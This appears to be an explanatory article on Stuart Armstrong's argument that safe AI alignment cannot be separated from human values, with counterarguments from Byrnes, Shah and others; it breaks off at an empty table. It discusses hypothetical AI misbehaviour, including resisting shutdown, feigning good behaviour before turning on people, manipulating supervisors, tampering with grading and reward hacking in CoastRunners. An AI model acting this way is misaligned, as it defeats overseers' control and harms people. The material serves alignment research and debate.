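# Armstrong's thesis that safe alignment cannot be separated from human values

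## Background: two routes to a safe and powerful AI

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. The problem becomes more serious as systems become more powerful. A program that mislabels photographs does little damage, but a system that can invent technology, acquire resources and act faster than anyone can supervise it might do enormous damage while carrying out an ordinary instruction. Much of the theoretical work therefore concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

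In 2021 the researcher Stuart Armstrong published a short post on the AI Alignment Forum about the order in which alignment research should proceed. He often heard two views. General alignment is the view that researchers can first learn how to make a powerful AI do any chosen task safely, and then point it at human values. This route includes impact measures, formulas that penalise an AI for changing the world too much. Alignment via human values is the view that an AI can become safe only if its designers aim at human values from the start.

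Armstrong favors alignment via human values, and credited the ideas in the post to discussions with Rebecca Gorman. The choice between the two views matters because they lead to different research priorities. Armstrong acknowledged that if he is wrong, work on values may take time away from more urgent problems.

Stuart Armstrong worked on AI safety as a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and by 2022 he had moved to the company Aligned AI. That year, in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discussed concept extrapolation, which means extending an AI's concepts about the world sensibly to situations where things are different. Value extrapolation means doing the same with human values. He was still pursuing it in 2026, under the name "value generalisation", in *Value generalisation theory of change*.

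### The strawberry task

Armstrong's example of general alignment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate without causing a catastrophe. The strawberries must be identical down to the cells, but not down to the molecules.

Yudkowsky explained why he chose this task in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). Nobody can copy a strawberry that finely, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, but such a copy is clearly physically possible. The task also has no obvious moral content, since it resembles neither a trolley problem nor a question about human flourishing. Yudkowsky nevertheless put it at "90% of the work, if not 99%".

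Suppose an AI cares only about maximizing the probability that the two strawberries end up on the plate. It could be dangerous without any malice. Building more superintelligences to help, preventing anyone from switching it off, and putting giant fortresses around the strawberries would each raise that probability a little further, and nothing in the goal itself counts against doing so.

Yudkowsky considered such side effects a small part of the problem. He thought the larger difficulty was getting a sufficiently advanced AI to aim at any particular thing at all. He compared training AI systems to natural selection, which optimised humans very hard for spreading copies of their genes but produced creatures with hundreds of smaller goals and no explicit goal of spreading their genes. Similarly, developers who train a system hard to copy strawberries might get a general intelligence that has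 a different goal.

Armstrong wrote that success would show three things about the AI. It is superpowered, since the task is beyond present human ability. It does the task as intended, without twisting the definition of "strawberry" or "cellular" to make the task easier. And it is safe, because it has not drastically rearranged the world for the sake of one small job. He added that the AI might be pretending and preparing to turn on people later, or might have behaved well only because it was shut in a box with the materials it needed. The interesting case is therefore an AI that could have reconfigured the world but chose not to.

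Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), divided the task in much the same way. Copying strawberries at the level of cells requires a capable AI, and getting strawberries instead of some other product shows that its makers can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares allowed one alternative explanation, that the AI has become very well aligned to "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". This leaves open how much an AI must know about people to do nothing that matters to them, which is close to the question Armstrong's argument depends on.

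### Adding the values afterwards

Under the general alignment plan, operators introduce human values once an AI can pass a test of this kind, and they don't have to write those values out. In Armstrong's sketch, they tell the AI to work out what certain moral philosophers would conclude if they thought for a thousand years, and then to do that. The instruction can be short because it specifies how to find the answer and leaves the work to the AI. This assumes that the strawberry stage went well, since a system that would twist the meaning of "strawberry" could just as easily twist the meaning of "conclude".

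Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a more elaborate target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, a superintelligence would do what existing people would want if they knew the facts, had considered the arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He did not intend it for a first attempt. Soares likewise recommended giving the first very capable systems simple, limited goals that would end the period of acute danger, and only then handing the future to some process that can reliably discover what humans value. He recommended this order because he thinks directing such a system at any goal is harder than choosing the goal.

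Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. One approach is to build a "sovereign", an AI whose goals exactly match people's extrapolated wishes, so it is safe to run even if no one can stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which does not want exactly what people want but still does not kill them or take over. He considered both unworkable, though he thought the corrigible design somewhat less hopeless. He argued that human values are too complicated to teach on the first try, and that corrigibility conflicts with a lesson implied by almost any goal, that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

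This distinction is similar to Armstrong's but not quite the same. Yudkowsky was comparing two kinds of finished AI, while Armstrong was asking whether we can solve safety before we work on values. Someone could favour a corrigible AI and still believe that making it corrigible requires knowing a good deal about what people care about.

### Trying to do what someone wants

This debate is difficult partly because researchers use "alignment" in broader and narrower senses. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition, now usually called intent alignment. It says that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

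Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the employer would mind. These are failures of knowledge or ability, and they don't make the assistant misaligned. For example, an assistant who buys apples because they think the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is still aligned in Christiano's sense because they are trying to do what the employer wants. An aligned assistant can also misjudge whether to ask first, which depends on how important the decision is, how confident they are in their guess and how annoying the question would be.

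Giving an AI all of a person's values is a much larger task. The AI would need preferences that matched the person's own in every situation, including strange ones the person has never considered. An intent-aligned AI can be ignorant of most of these preferences, as long as it has the right motive and understands enough to notice when its ignorance matters. Christiano deliberately separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, partly because he thought the second problem was less urgent.

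Values are still part of the problem under this definition. Christiano called it extremely imprecise, and found the phrase "what the operator wants" even more troublesome than the word "trying". He considered clarifying that phrase part of the alignment problem, and thought nobody could build an AI that met the definition until the phrase was clearer. Intent alignment therefore falls somewhere between Armstrong's two routes. It refers to a person's wants from the outset, as alignment via human values requires, but does not require a complete account of them.

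### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

If an AI is to have human values at any stage, it must get them from somewhere. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, programmers usually write the reward function by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cited the boat-racing game CoastRunners as an example of how this goes wrong. An AI agent discovered that it could get a high score by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course.

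An alternative is to let the AI watch people and infer what they want, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers who use it normally assume that people act in their own best interests, apart from random errors. But people often make systematic mistakes, such as discounting the future inconsistently or letting irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an AI could infer about a person's wants without knowing in advance how rational the person was.

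Armstrong and Mindermann's model has three parts. A reward function R gives each combination of situation and action a score between −1 and 1. A policy π lists the action the person takes in each situation. A planner p, which contains all of the person's intelligence, ignorance and bias, turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π. The AI observes π and has to infer p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the AI knows π perfectly, so it can already predict everything the person would do.

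This is still not enough. Take someone who always chooses tea over coffee. Perhaps tea scores 1 and coffee −1, and the person picks the higher score. Or perhaps the scores are reversed, and the person picks the lower one. Both accounts predict tea every time, but an AI that adopted the wrong one would give the person coffee.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the reward −R then produces the same behaviour π as giving p the reward R, because the minus signs cancel: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A rational person with one set of values therefore behaves identically in every situation to an anti-rational person with the opposite values. In fact, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

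Simplicity cannot separate a person's values from their exact negation, although most people would call the anti-rational account absurd and say that a sensible AI should prefer the simplest explanation. That preference, known as Occam's razor, usually does resolve such ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A program for −p and −R is only slightly longer than one for p and R, since it needs just the additional instruction to negate both.

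Some of the other accounts that fit the behaviour are simpler still:

| Planner and reward | Reading of the person | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| p with R | Has recognisable wants and recognisable biases | Probably well above the minimum |
| −p with −R | Has the opposite wants and plans in the opposite way | About the same as p with R |
| A planner that ignores reward, with zero reward everywhere | Wants nothing and simply acts | Near the minimum |
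| A planner that takes the best immediate reward, with reward 1 for whatever the person in fact does | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs | Near the minimum |
| The last pair with both parts negated | Does the worst possible thing at every step | Near the minimum |

Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much simpler than π. The accounts in the last three rows are barely more complex than π.

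Only part of this argument has been proved. A short proof shows that the first two rows are nearly equal in complexity, assuming a reasonable programming language in which operations such as negation take little code. Someone could invent a perverse language that gave the correct account the shortest code, but they would need to know the correct account already. The high complexity of the first row is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann supported it by pointing out that a realistic account must give the exact size of each bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. They also cited evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual over time. However, the sign reversal alone causes most of the problem, and it does not depend on the conjecture.

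Their poker example makes the reversal less artificial. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only an unlikely four tens would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she has the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his manner, that he has it. In this situation the two motives are exact negatives of each other, and her call fits both. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might identify her motive by checking whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

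People make judgements of this kind about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They called these normative assumptions, and compared their result with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They suggested that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, might allow an AI to infer the rest. But those few assumptions cannot come from observed behaviour, however accurately an AI can predict it.

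## Armstrong's case that safety requires human values

Although the strawberry task has no obvious moral content, Armstrong thinks an AI could pass it only if it already knew a great deal about what people value. His 2021 argument takes up a few paragraphs and comes to roughly this:

1. A powerful AI that nobody has shut in a box can affect the world, and cannot avoid doing so.
2. People want it to have no large or dangerous effects.
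3. Human values determine which effects count as large or dangerous.
4. Every action therefore involves a trade-off between effects, and the AI needs a good understanding of human values to make that trade-off acceptably.

The test partly assumes the first premise. Armstrong added that any agent changes things just by existing, so an AI could not follow an instruction to "have no effect". Small disturbances grow through chaotic systems such as the weather, people react to the news that a superintelligence exists, and an AI that finds it efficient to order more supplies will order them.

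The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose the AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, that effect is enormous, and killing every human is trivial by comparison. An AI trying to minimise physical disturbance might therefore kill everyone if that helped it correct the orbits. People are indifferent to the orbits but care intensely about some physically tiny things, such as who owns what and whether someone makes a key invention.

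Armstrong's other example concerns what happens after the task. Suppose the AI copies the strawberry using swarms of nanobots, which collect materials without disrupting civilisation. The nanobots still exist once the strawberries are on the plate. The AI then has to decide which people, if any, may use them, and it cannot base that decision on any measure of physical disturbance.

### Objections to the inference

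Armstrong listed chaotic changes in the weather among the large effects that people don't mind. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that people leave the weather to luck because they can't control it, and that they would care very much about it if they could steer a hurricane away from a coastal city. The commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to make an apple fall off a table, and which finds that running a fan for a few minutes will make it fall, but only by subtly steering a hurricane. A person who switched on the fan would be blameless, but an AI would be choosing the hurricane because it foresaw it.

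Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent to changes that preserve the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days early or late. That seems right for drizzle but less so for hurricanes, since a storm that comes six days later may hit different people. The objection helps his argument more than it harms it, because the better an AI can predict its side effects, the more of them become choices.

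Another commenter raised a more damaging objection, agreeing that safety requires serious engagement with human values but doubting that the AI must know them well enough to improve the world, since it may be easier to recognise that an effect is morally neutral than that it is good. Armstrong answered that if a neutral act involves trade-offs, the AI has to weigh the good against the bad, and so must know about both.

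This argument works for actions whose good and bad effects cancel out. It doesn't cover actions that have no significant effects of either kind, and an AI could try to confine itself to those. Elsewhere in the discussion, Armstrong said the key point was whether an AI could have a genuinely low impact, as opposed to leaving things fine on balance. Inventing new biotechnology to copy a strawberry is not obviously low-impact.

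The objection most relevant to the order of research is that a method might align an AI with any set of values X, so researchers could develop the method first and then let X be human values. The commenter who raised this agreed that calling an AI safe in the abstract makes little sense, and thought Armstrong's argument did count against impact measures, but saw no reason in it to think that a general method of installing values is impossible. Someone else named problems that look independent of human values, such as the risk that training instils the wrong goal.

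A related exchange suggests an answer. One side argued that AIs that design more powerful successors will need some way to pass on their goals, and that people could use the same method, if it is general enough, to give the first AI its goals. The other side replied that this assumes we already have the values. It does, but researchers might not have to wait for the values before working on the method. The four premises count against the possibility of a finished AI that is safe without any human values. They don't settle whether researchers could develop the method of installing values separately.

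### Some knowledge of values, or nearly all of it

Even if all four premises hold, they support only the modest conclusion that a safe and powerful AI needs some knowledge of human values. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted this conclusion but called it very weak, because even the language model GPT-3 contained a great deal of information about human values. Armstrong wanted a much stronger conclusion. He granted that a superintelligence could make a cup of tea without destroying the world, but he thought that to judge which side effects were acceptable, it would need such a large part of human preferences that "very little remains to define full alignment".

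Armstrong's premises do not support a conclusion that strong. A guest in a stranger's house needs to know what is fragile and what is private, but not how the host hopes to spend their retirement. One commenter similarly argued that an AI that copied strawberries safely might still not know how to combine different people's preferences or extend human values to weird situations.

Armstrong's case that safety requires human values depends on situations unlike any that people have experienced. He argued that a superintelligence has to estimate their value, "if only to avoid these situations".

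### Model splintering

People state a goal in terms of a model of the world. Model splintering occurs when those terms no longer fit because the world, or the agent's model of it, has changed.

A simple model of gases describes them by pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and treats them all alike. A better model also includes the space that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from one gas to another. What was a single situation in the old model, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure", becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on in the new one. If someone's instructions mentioned only "a litre of gas", it is now unclear whether they apply to every gas or only some, a question that couldn't be stated in the old model.

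The same can happen to values. Shah's example was honour, which people in the past might have valued as a single thing. The concept has since split into several more specific ideas, and it is unclear how a reward for honour should apply to them.

Armstrong also gave a formal version. He wrote a model as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model roughly holds, and Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A refinement M\* covers everything M covers and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q takes environments in the new model back to old ones, for instance by ignoring the extra detail. A reward function R\* on the new model faithfully translates a reward function R on the old one when R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that corresponds to an old one.

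There are often many faithful translations. Armstrong borrowed a toy example from Yudkowsky in which every object is either a smooth red cube that doesn't glow or a furry blue egg that does. Suppose the reward is the number of red objects. In a finer model that also records shape and glow, counting the cubes gives the same score, as does counting the smooth objects or the ones that don't glow. So does any weighted mix of these counts whose weights add up to 1. Nothing has splintered yet, because all these translations agree.

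A furry red cube then raises the count by colour but not the count by texture, though both counts are faithful to the original reward. By Armstrong's definition, a reward function splinters when its natural translations disagree in this way. The word "natural" is necessary because otherwise an absurd rule such as "count every red object except that one" would make every reward function splinter. Armstrong admitted that the definition contains vague terms. Deciding which extensions are natural is close to the judgement he wants an AI to have.

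In the AXRP interview, Armstrong connected splintering with an AI's power. One way to think of an increase in capability is as a change in the AI's model of the world that lets it find new ways to influence that world. If its goals keep their old definitions while the model changes, the result will be "hideously wrong". On this view, the process that makes an AI superpowered also causes splintering, so splintering is not a rare accident.

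### Morally underdefined situations

Sometimes people know the answer when the AI doesn't. But some situations are so unlike past experience that people have no settled view of their moral worth either. Armstrong calls these situations morally underdefined. His main example, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, is an AI chief executive that learns to maximise a company's stock value from examples of good and bad decisions.

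In one scenario, an AI running a company avoids the obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. But the shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence. They gain great status from them, and the teddies turn out to be good listeners and excellent managers of social media accounts.

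Two things have splintered. The first is the link between shareholder value and share price. The AI gave the shareholders value while sending the share price to zero, which is unexpected but not morally puzzling, since someone could compare what the owners gained with what they lost. The second is the morality of making the teddies, which is harder to judge. Armstrong thought he needed to think more and know more, for instance about whether the teddies could suffer, and that he might decide either way.

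People do reach decisions in such cases, though the outcome may depend on which analogy they think of first or how they heard the story. Armstrong's favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. Whether a president could act to prevent secession had never come up before. Abraham Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, while Lincoln claimed war powers to do so. Both positions extended existing precedents. Armstrong argues that such human extensions vary but are rarely stupid; hardly anyone, for example, concludes that hacking the stock ticker is the right thing to do.

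Armstrong gave an example with far higher stakes than teddies, in which engineers learn to copy human minds into computers, but imperfectly. This would end death and perhaps most suffering. However, the copies might lose their memories after a year of subjective time and have to look them up as stored images and videos, or their personalities might change subtly. Armstrong asked what people would give up for this technology and how much they would risk to avoid a bad version. He also asked whether they would accept an extra 1% chance of human extinction.

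Armstrong argues that even an AI that only copies strawberries could meet such a case, because a superintelligence can foresee the distant effects of ordinary choices. Suppose the cheapest company the AI could set up would hire someone who then spends the salary on making the teddies. The AI has to decide whether to pay extra to avoid hiring that person. A human employer wouldn't know how the salary would be spent, and nobody would blame them. Telling the AI to ignore what its employees do with their wages would also be a moral rule, and a poor one if the AI can foresee that an employee will build a weapon.

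Armstrong concludes from this that a safe AI needs nearly all knowledge of human values, not just some. If almost every plan has side effects of this kind, even an AI with a modest task must be able to extend human values to new situations, and that skill is also most of what full alignment would need. The argument is weaker if an AI can recognise such situations and avoid them without working out how good or bad they are.

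### Why "almost" sufficient

Armstrong therefore considers value extrapolation necessary for alignment. He also called it almost sufficient, because he felt that skill in handling splintering and some basic information about human values would be enough to align even a very powerful AI. He offered this in 2021 as a personal view with little argument, but in 2026 he explained more fully that the better an AI is at extending values, the less precise its starting instructions have to be. For example, Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* understands that he must throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom, so no one has to forbid him to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace.

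The word "almost" is there mainly because an AI needs some information about human values to start from. Being good at extending values doesn't give it any values to extend, and the Occam's razor result implies that it can't get them from behaviour alone. Armstrong also acknowledged that some people have bad values, which an AI could extend just as skilfully.

Safety may not require full extrapolation. When Armstrong first described model splintering, he wrote that a few steps of reasonable extension might be enough. For example, people don't need to settle the morality of creating a race of willing slaves if they never create one. He also thought that low-impact designs might have to deal with only some of the ambiguity. These concessions fit the modest conclusion better than the strong one.

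*Value generalisation theory of change* also divides the skill into three parts: an AI must recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters to values, work out which of its features to use, and then reach a good decision. An AI that could do only the first might stop and ask for help, which is much less than full alignment. It would still need to know something about values, because nearly every situation is new in some respect and most of that novelty is harmless.

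### The 2026 restatement

In 2026 Armstrong rebuilt the argument around splintering. Goals such as saving lives or making money refer to features of a model, and a description of the world in terms of quantum fields contains neither lives nor money. Nobody can define "human" or "conscious mind" precisely enough to cover every possible future. Yet "prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction, because people know what it means in ordinary cases and have some idea how to extend it. An AI that optimises hard makes the gap between the stated goal and the intended one more dangerous, because it searches for unusual ways to score well, and the two goals are most likely to differ in unusual cases.

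Factual models have the same problem in a milder form. *Value generalisation theory of change* points out that scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. They could do this because a factual concept only needs to help them predict or control the world. An AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop "suffering" when the concept stops being useful for prediction, so it has to redefine and extend it. Unlimited observation and computing power would eventually settle the factual questions but not the moral choices.

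Armstrong also distinguished between an AI that knows what people would consider best and one that acts on it. He wants researchers to build value extrapolation into an AI's goals explicitly, because the ability is of little use if the AI doesn't act on it. This partly answers Shah's remark about GPT-3, but it also brings Armstrong closer to his opponents. Getting an AI to act on what it knows looks much like the problem of aiming an AI at any chosen goal, which Yudkowsky and Soares thought was the harder part.

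One drawback of the plan is that as an AI gets better at extending values, it will probably also get better at extending factual concepts, and so become more capable. Progress on factual concepts, though, will probably not help with values. Armstrong concluded that researchers should work on extending values early, using weaker and more controllable models. He believes that current language models lack the human ability to generalise in new situations and are unlikely to develop it. His case does not depend on that belief, and he thinks the research is more urgent if he is wrong.

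Armstrong's boldest claim is that researchers cannot divide alignment into simpler problems without value extrapolation. He spent years looking for ways to do so and found only methods that worked within narrow limits. One of them makes an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI won't try to stop anyone from pressing the off-button, or help them press it, and it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. People want an AI that respects the button's purpose, and such an AI has to work out what that purpose requires in each new situation.

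Human feedback leads to similar trouble. Requiring an AI to follow the uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed person seems to be a condition about information, but it also involves several other values. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but meaningless to that person, so the AI has to summarise and decide, for instance, whether the suffering of insects is important enough to mention. "Uncoerced" is also hard to define. Pointing a gun at someone is clearly coercion, but most people would want an AI to tell them "do this or your child dies" if that were true and there was no time to explain. They wouldn't want the AI to have created the danger, or to have let it develop when the AI could have stepped in sooner.

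These examples show how easily a simple safety condition can fail, but they don't show that every way of dividing the problem will fail. *Value generalisation theory of change* concludes only that alignment "likely can't be decomposed". The claim also risks becoming true by definition, so that no successful method could count against it. Armstrong considered whether some other method might succeed with only partial value extrapolation, and answered that the combination would amount to a solution to the full problem.

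When Armstrong introduced model splintering, he warned of a related danger, that "cure-alls cure nothing". In 2026 he wrote that the case depends on a judgement call about whether all these problems belong in one category. He proposed to test this by attempting the research and seeing whether the framework brings quick success or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems".

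## The case for partial knowledge of values and deference to people

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of Armstrong's argument in the discussion below the 2021 post. He wrote that no reasonable person would want a powerful AI whose motives had no connection to human values, preferences or norms. But he saw aiming an AI at a particular thing as a different technical problem from deciding what that thing should be. He thought the two problems overlapped relatively little, so he wanted researchers to work on both in parallel.

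Byrnes also denied that a safe AI must hold all of a person's values. An AI that did could go on pursuing someone's aims after that person had disappeared. He would settle for one that understands people well enough to avoid anything they would find even borderline unacceptable. It would still want to make its supervisor a cup of tea, but given a trolley problem, where every option harms someone, it would leave the decision to the supervisor.

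### Two requests to an assistant

Armstrong answered that an AI able to make tea safely would already know nearly everything that full alignment requires. Byrnes replied by imagining a woman called Alice giving instructions to a personal assistant.

Suppose Alice asks an assistant for as much help as possible, but wants it to be very sure to avoid anything she would regard as catastrophic. She is always fine with the assistant doing nothing. The assistant watches her, asks a lot of questions and sometimes fails to be useful. It acts only when several independent lines of evidence agree, for example when Alice has done similar things herself, has seemed happy when others did them, and has explicitly said yes. Byrnes thought a person could do this job.

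Now suppose Alice asks the assistant to turn her preferences into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and do whatever scores highest. The assistant's preferences must then match hers in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought this was far harder and far more likely to end in catastrophe, since Alice might describe something wrongly or the assistant might misunderstand her. Such a mistake need not be catastrophic with the cautious assistant, because other evidence may still stop it from acting.

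Byrnes suspected that Armstrong pictured alignment as a long list of things Alice cares about, such as keeping her teeth, watching football and having a nice view. If each item takes the same effort to teach, and safety requires most of the list, developers might as well teach the rest. Byrnes thought instead that an AI could form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial by watching many YouTube videos. More complex norms would require more videos, but making the AI want to follow them would take no more effort than for simple norms. Capturing one person's idiosyncrasies would take much more effort.

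If Byrnes is right, an AI may need to know a great deal about values without being correspondingly hard to align, though the fixed effort of aligning it can still be large. In later work on brain-like AI, he described a difficulty with learning from videos of other people's conduct. Developers want an AI that dislikes being deceptive itself, but one that dislikes deception by anybody might try to take control of people to prevent it. Byrnes did not know how to use examples of Alice deceiving Bob to make the AI itself reluctant to deceive.

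### Doing nothing when in doubt

Byrnes also sketched a decision rule in which the AI would compare each possible action with patterns such as "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and "I'm changing my own motivation and control systems". An action would be acceptable only if it matched each pattern by less than 1%. If no action passed, the AI would do nothing (NOOP, or "no operation") and leave the decision to people. They would have to keep the AI out of jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving a car or running the electric grid.

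An AI that always chose NOOP would be useless, so Byrnes wanted it to look for evidence that a doubtful plan was acceptable, usually by asking its supervisor. But the AI might word its question to steer the supervisor toward a particular answer. To prevent this, he suggested that the AI could press a button that sends a dump of its internal data instead of writing a question. A person would examine the data with interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what happens inside an AI, and could then edit the AI's motives.

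Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deployed, and both would take the world into uncharted territory. Byrnes proposed making "push the world into uncharted territory" another unacceptable pattern. If the AI found a way to solve global warming that required doing this, it would press the button, hoping its supervisor might permit the plan.

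Another commenter doubted that such criteria could guide the AI's search for plans. An optimiser that searches for any plan that meets written criteria will tend to find plans that meet them but break rules nobody thought to write down. The criteria might still be useful for checking ideas the AI had generated in some other way.

Byrnes was later cautiously optimistic that a monitor could detect when an AI's concepts were breaking down. For instance, the AI's internal assessments of a plan might become very uncertain or diverge in ways they never had before. He found it much harder to say what the AI should do next. Freezing would be tolerable in an early system, which could still help to design a safer successor. But if the AI froze all the time, he expected programmers to turn down its caution until it did something useful, and it was unclear whether the remaining caution would keep people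 safe.

### Asking, and asking how to ask

Rohin Shah relied more on having the AI ask people questions. He wanted AI systems to do what a well-motivated human would do when working on someone else's behalf, which is close to intent alignment. In Armstrong's case of the two designs, the AI would describe both to the person in charge, truthfully explain the consequences of each, and ask which to choose.

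A superintelligence might be able to predict that a person's answer will depend on the order of its questions. In that case, Shah said, it should ask the person how they want to be asked. If that doesn't settle it, it can choose at random or take an average, and if there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess. Shah thought most imagined disasters from incomplete knowledge of values were unlikely to happen, could be solved by deferring to people, or didn't matter very much.

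Choosing at random makes sense when a person has no settled preference and little depends on the result. It is harder to accept in a morally underdefined situation with high stakes, such as Armstrong's example of imperfect mind copying. People may have no settled view beforehand but still care deeply afterwards which option the AI picked.

### Armstrong's reply of December 2021

Armstrong answered both proposals in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*. Against Byrnes, he argued that an AI could behave in typical ways and achieve typical results by very untypical means. Suppose it makes an explanatory video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, but chooses a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that particular viewer. An observer would see an ordinary video persuading someone. If the AI's goal is to seem typical to human observers, it can do whatever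 it likes as long as everything looks fine to them.

Byrnes replied that this objection applied to a different way of teaching norm-following, in which people grade the AI's actions and train it to get high grades. He agreed that such an AI would probably learn to appear helpful, or would tamper with the grading, unless developers had other techniques such as much better interpretability. He proposed instead that the AI learn the concept of being helpful and following norms, and then check its whole plan, as the AI itself understands it, against that concept. The AI knows that the colours will hypnotise the viewer, so its own check should reject the video. This meets the objection if the AI's concept of norm-following covers manipulation by a method nobody has seen before, which is a modest case of value extrapolation.

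Armstrong thought Shah's plan was potentially powerful, and compared it to a scaled-up version of informed consent. But a rule about asking for feedback would not contain a malevolent superintelligence, which would use all its ingenuity to defeat the rule's purpose. An AI that cared only about following the rule would not be enough either, because it might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who constantly gave it feedback. The AI therefore has to be well-motivated already.

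Even a well-motivated AI has to know when to ask people what they want. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vitally important if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. Armstrong wanted the AI to ask about things that matter to people, in a way that draws out their genuine preferences, and to ask how to ask when those preferences are importantly ambiguous. He considered a simpler rule, that the AI should start asking how to ask once it could get any answer it wanted. But it might have that power from the start, and people don't want an elaborate consultation about every small movement.

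Armstrong concluded that all this would be much easier for an AI that already knew people's extrapolated preferences, and that it was "not clear at all" whether any other AI could do it. This does not show that the AI must know those preferences. The cat example requires knowing that cats can suffer and that their owners care, which is part of the common sense that Byrnes and Shah already allowed.

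In the reply, Armstrong also wrote that everyone in the discussion agreed that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, but that it needs enough "structural assumptions" to deduce more of them as required. Shah thought a system of human feedback could serve as such an assumption, while Armstrong doubted that people could define such a system well enough without first solving value extrapolation. He suggested that other kinds of value learning might make the AI well-motivated enough to use feedback, which would then improve its knowledge of values. This concedes a good deal, since he originally claimed that a safe AI would need almost all of human values from the start.

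### Helping an alien

Shah saw no reason why the AI should need a person's extrapolated preferences to ask good questions. A human called Alice could help Bob in all the ways Armstrong described without knowing what Bob would want after long reflection. Shah thought she could even help an alien. She would make mistakes, but presumably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that saying a certain word is the worst thing possible.

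Armstrong objected that Alice would only project human assumptions onto the alien unless she had a theory of its mind, meaning a way to tell what its behaviour and statements reveal about what it wants. Shah answered that she should learn that theory first and be very conservative until she had. He found it surprising, despite the Occam's razor result, that a very intelligent Alice might be unable to learn it.

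In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong distinguished two claims. The strong claim is that Alice could not learn the alien's mind even with infinite time and perfect rationality. The weak claim is that she could not learn it in a reasonable time, even if she were clever, motivated and well-resourced. To illustrate the difficulty, he reversed the roles and imagined an alien visitor studying humans.

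The visitor notices that people say different things in public and in private, and different things when emotional and when calm. Among her own species, emotional public statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same of humans. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but their servile behaviour towards the powerful fits the praise better.

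Correcting her is difficult. If someone calmly takes her aside to explain, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. If they stage an emotional public announcement instead, it seems oddly artificial, and she concludes that it is no more sincere than their calm private remarks. She is right about that, since the two are about equally sincere. But she already discounts calm private remarks, so she discounts the announcement too, and her overall theory becomes harder to dislodge.

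One commenter was surprised by the visitor's confidence and would have expected her to be too uncertain to act. This supports Shah's advice to be conservative, but only if the visitor knows that she might be misreading people. She could misread them and still predict their behaviour very well, so accurate predictions would not reveal the mistake. Another commenter pointed out that developers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and that it should be able to learn from these which kind of speech to trust. Armstrong also thought labels were necessary, but left open whether a few simple assumptions would be enough. He concluded that an AI "may need stronger assumptions than we expect" before it can deduce human preferences from observation.

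### Wei Dai's five cases

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, challenged Shah from the other side. Dai worried that an AI could sincerely try to do what its user wants and still leave the user exposed to serious dangers, and offered five cases.

| Case | Shah's answer | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
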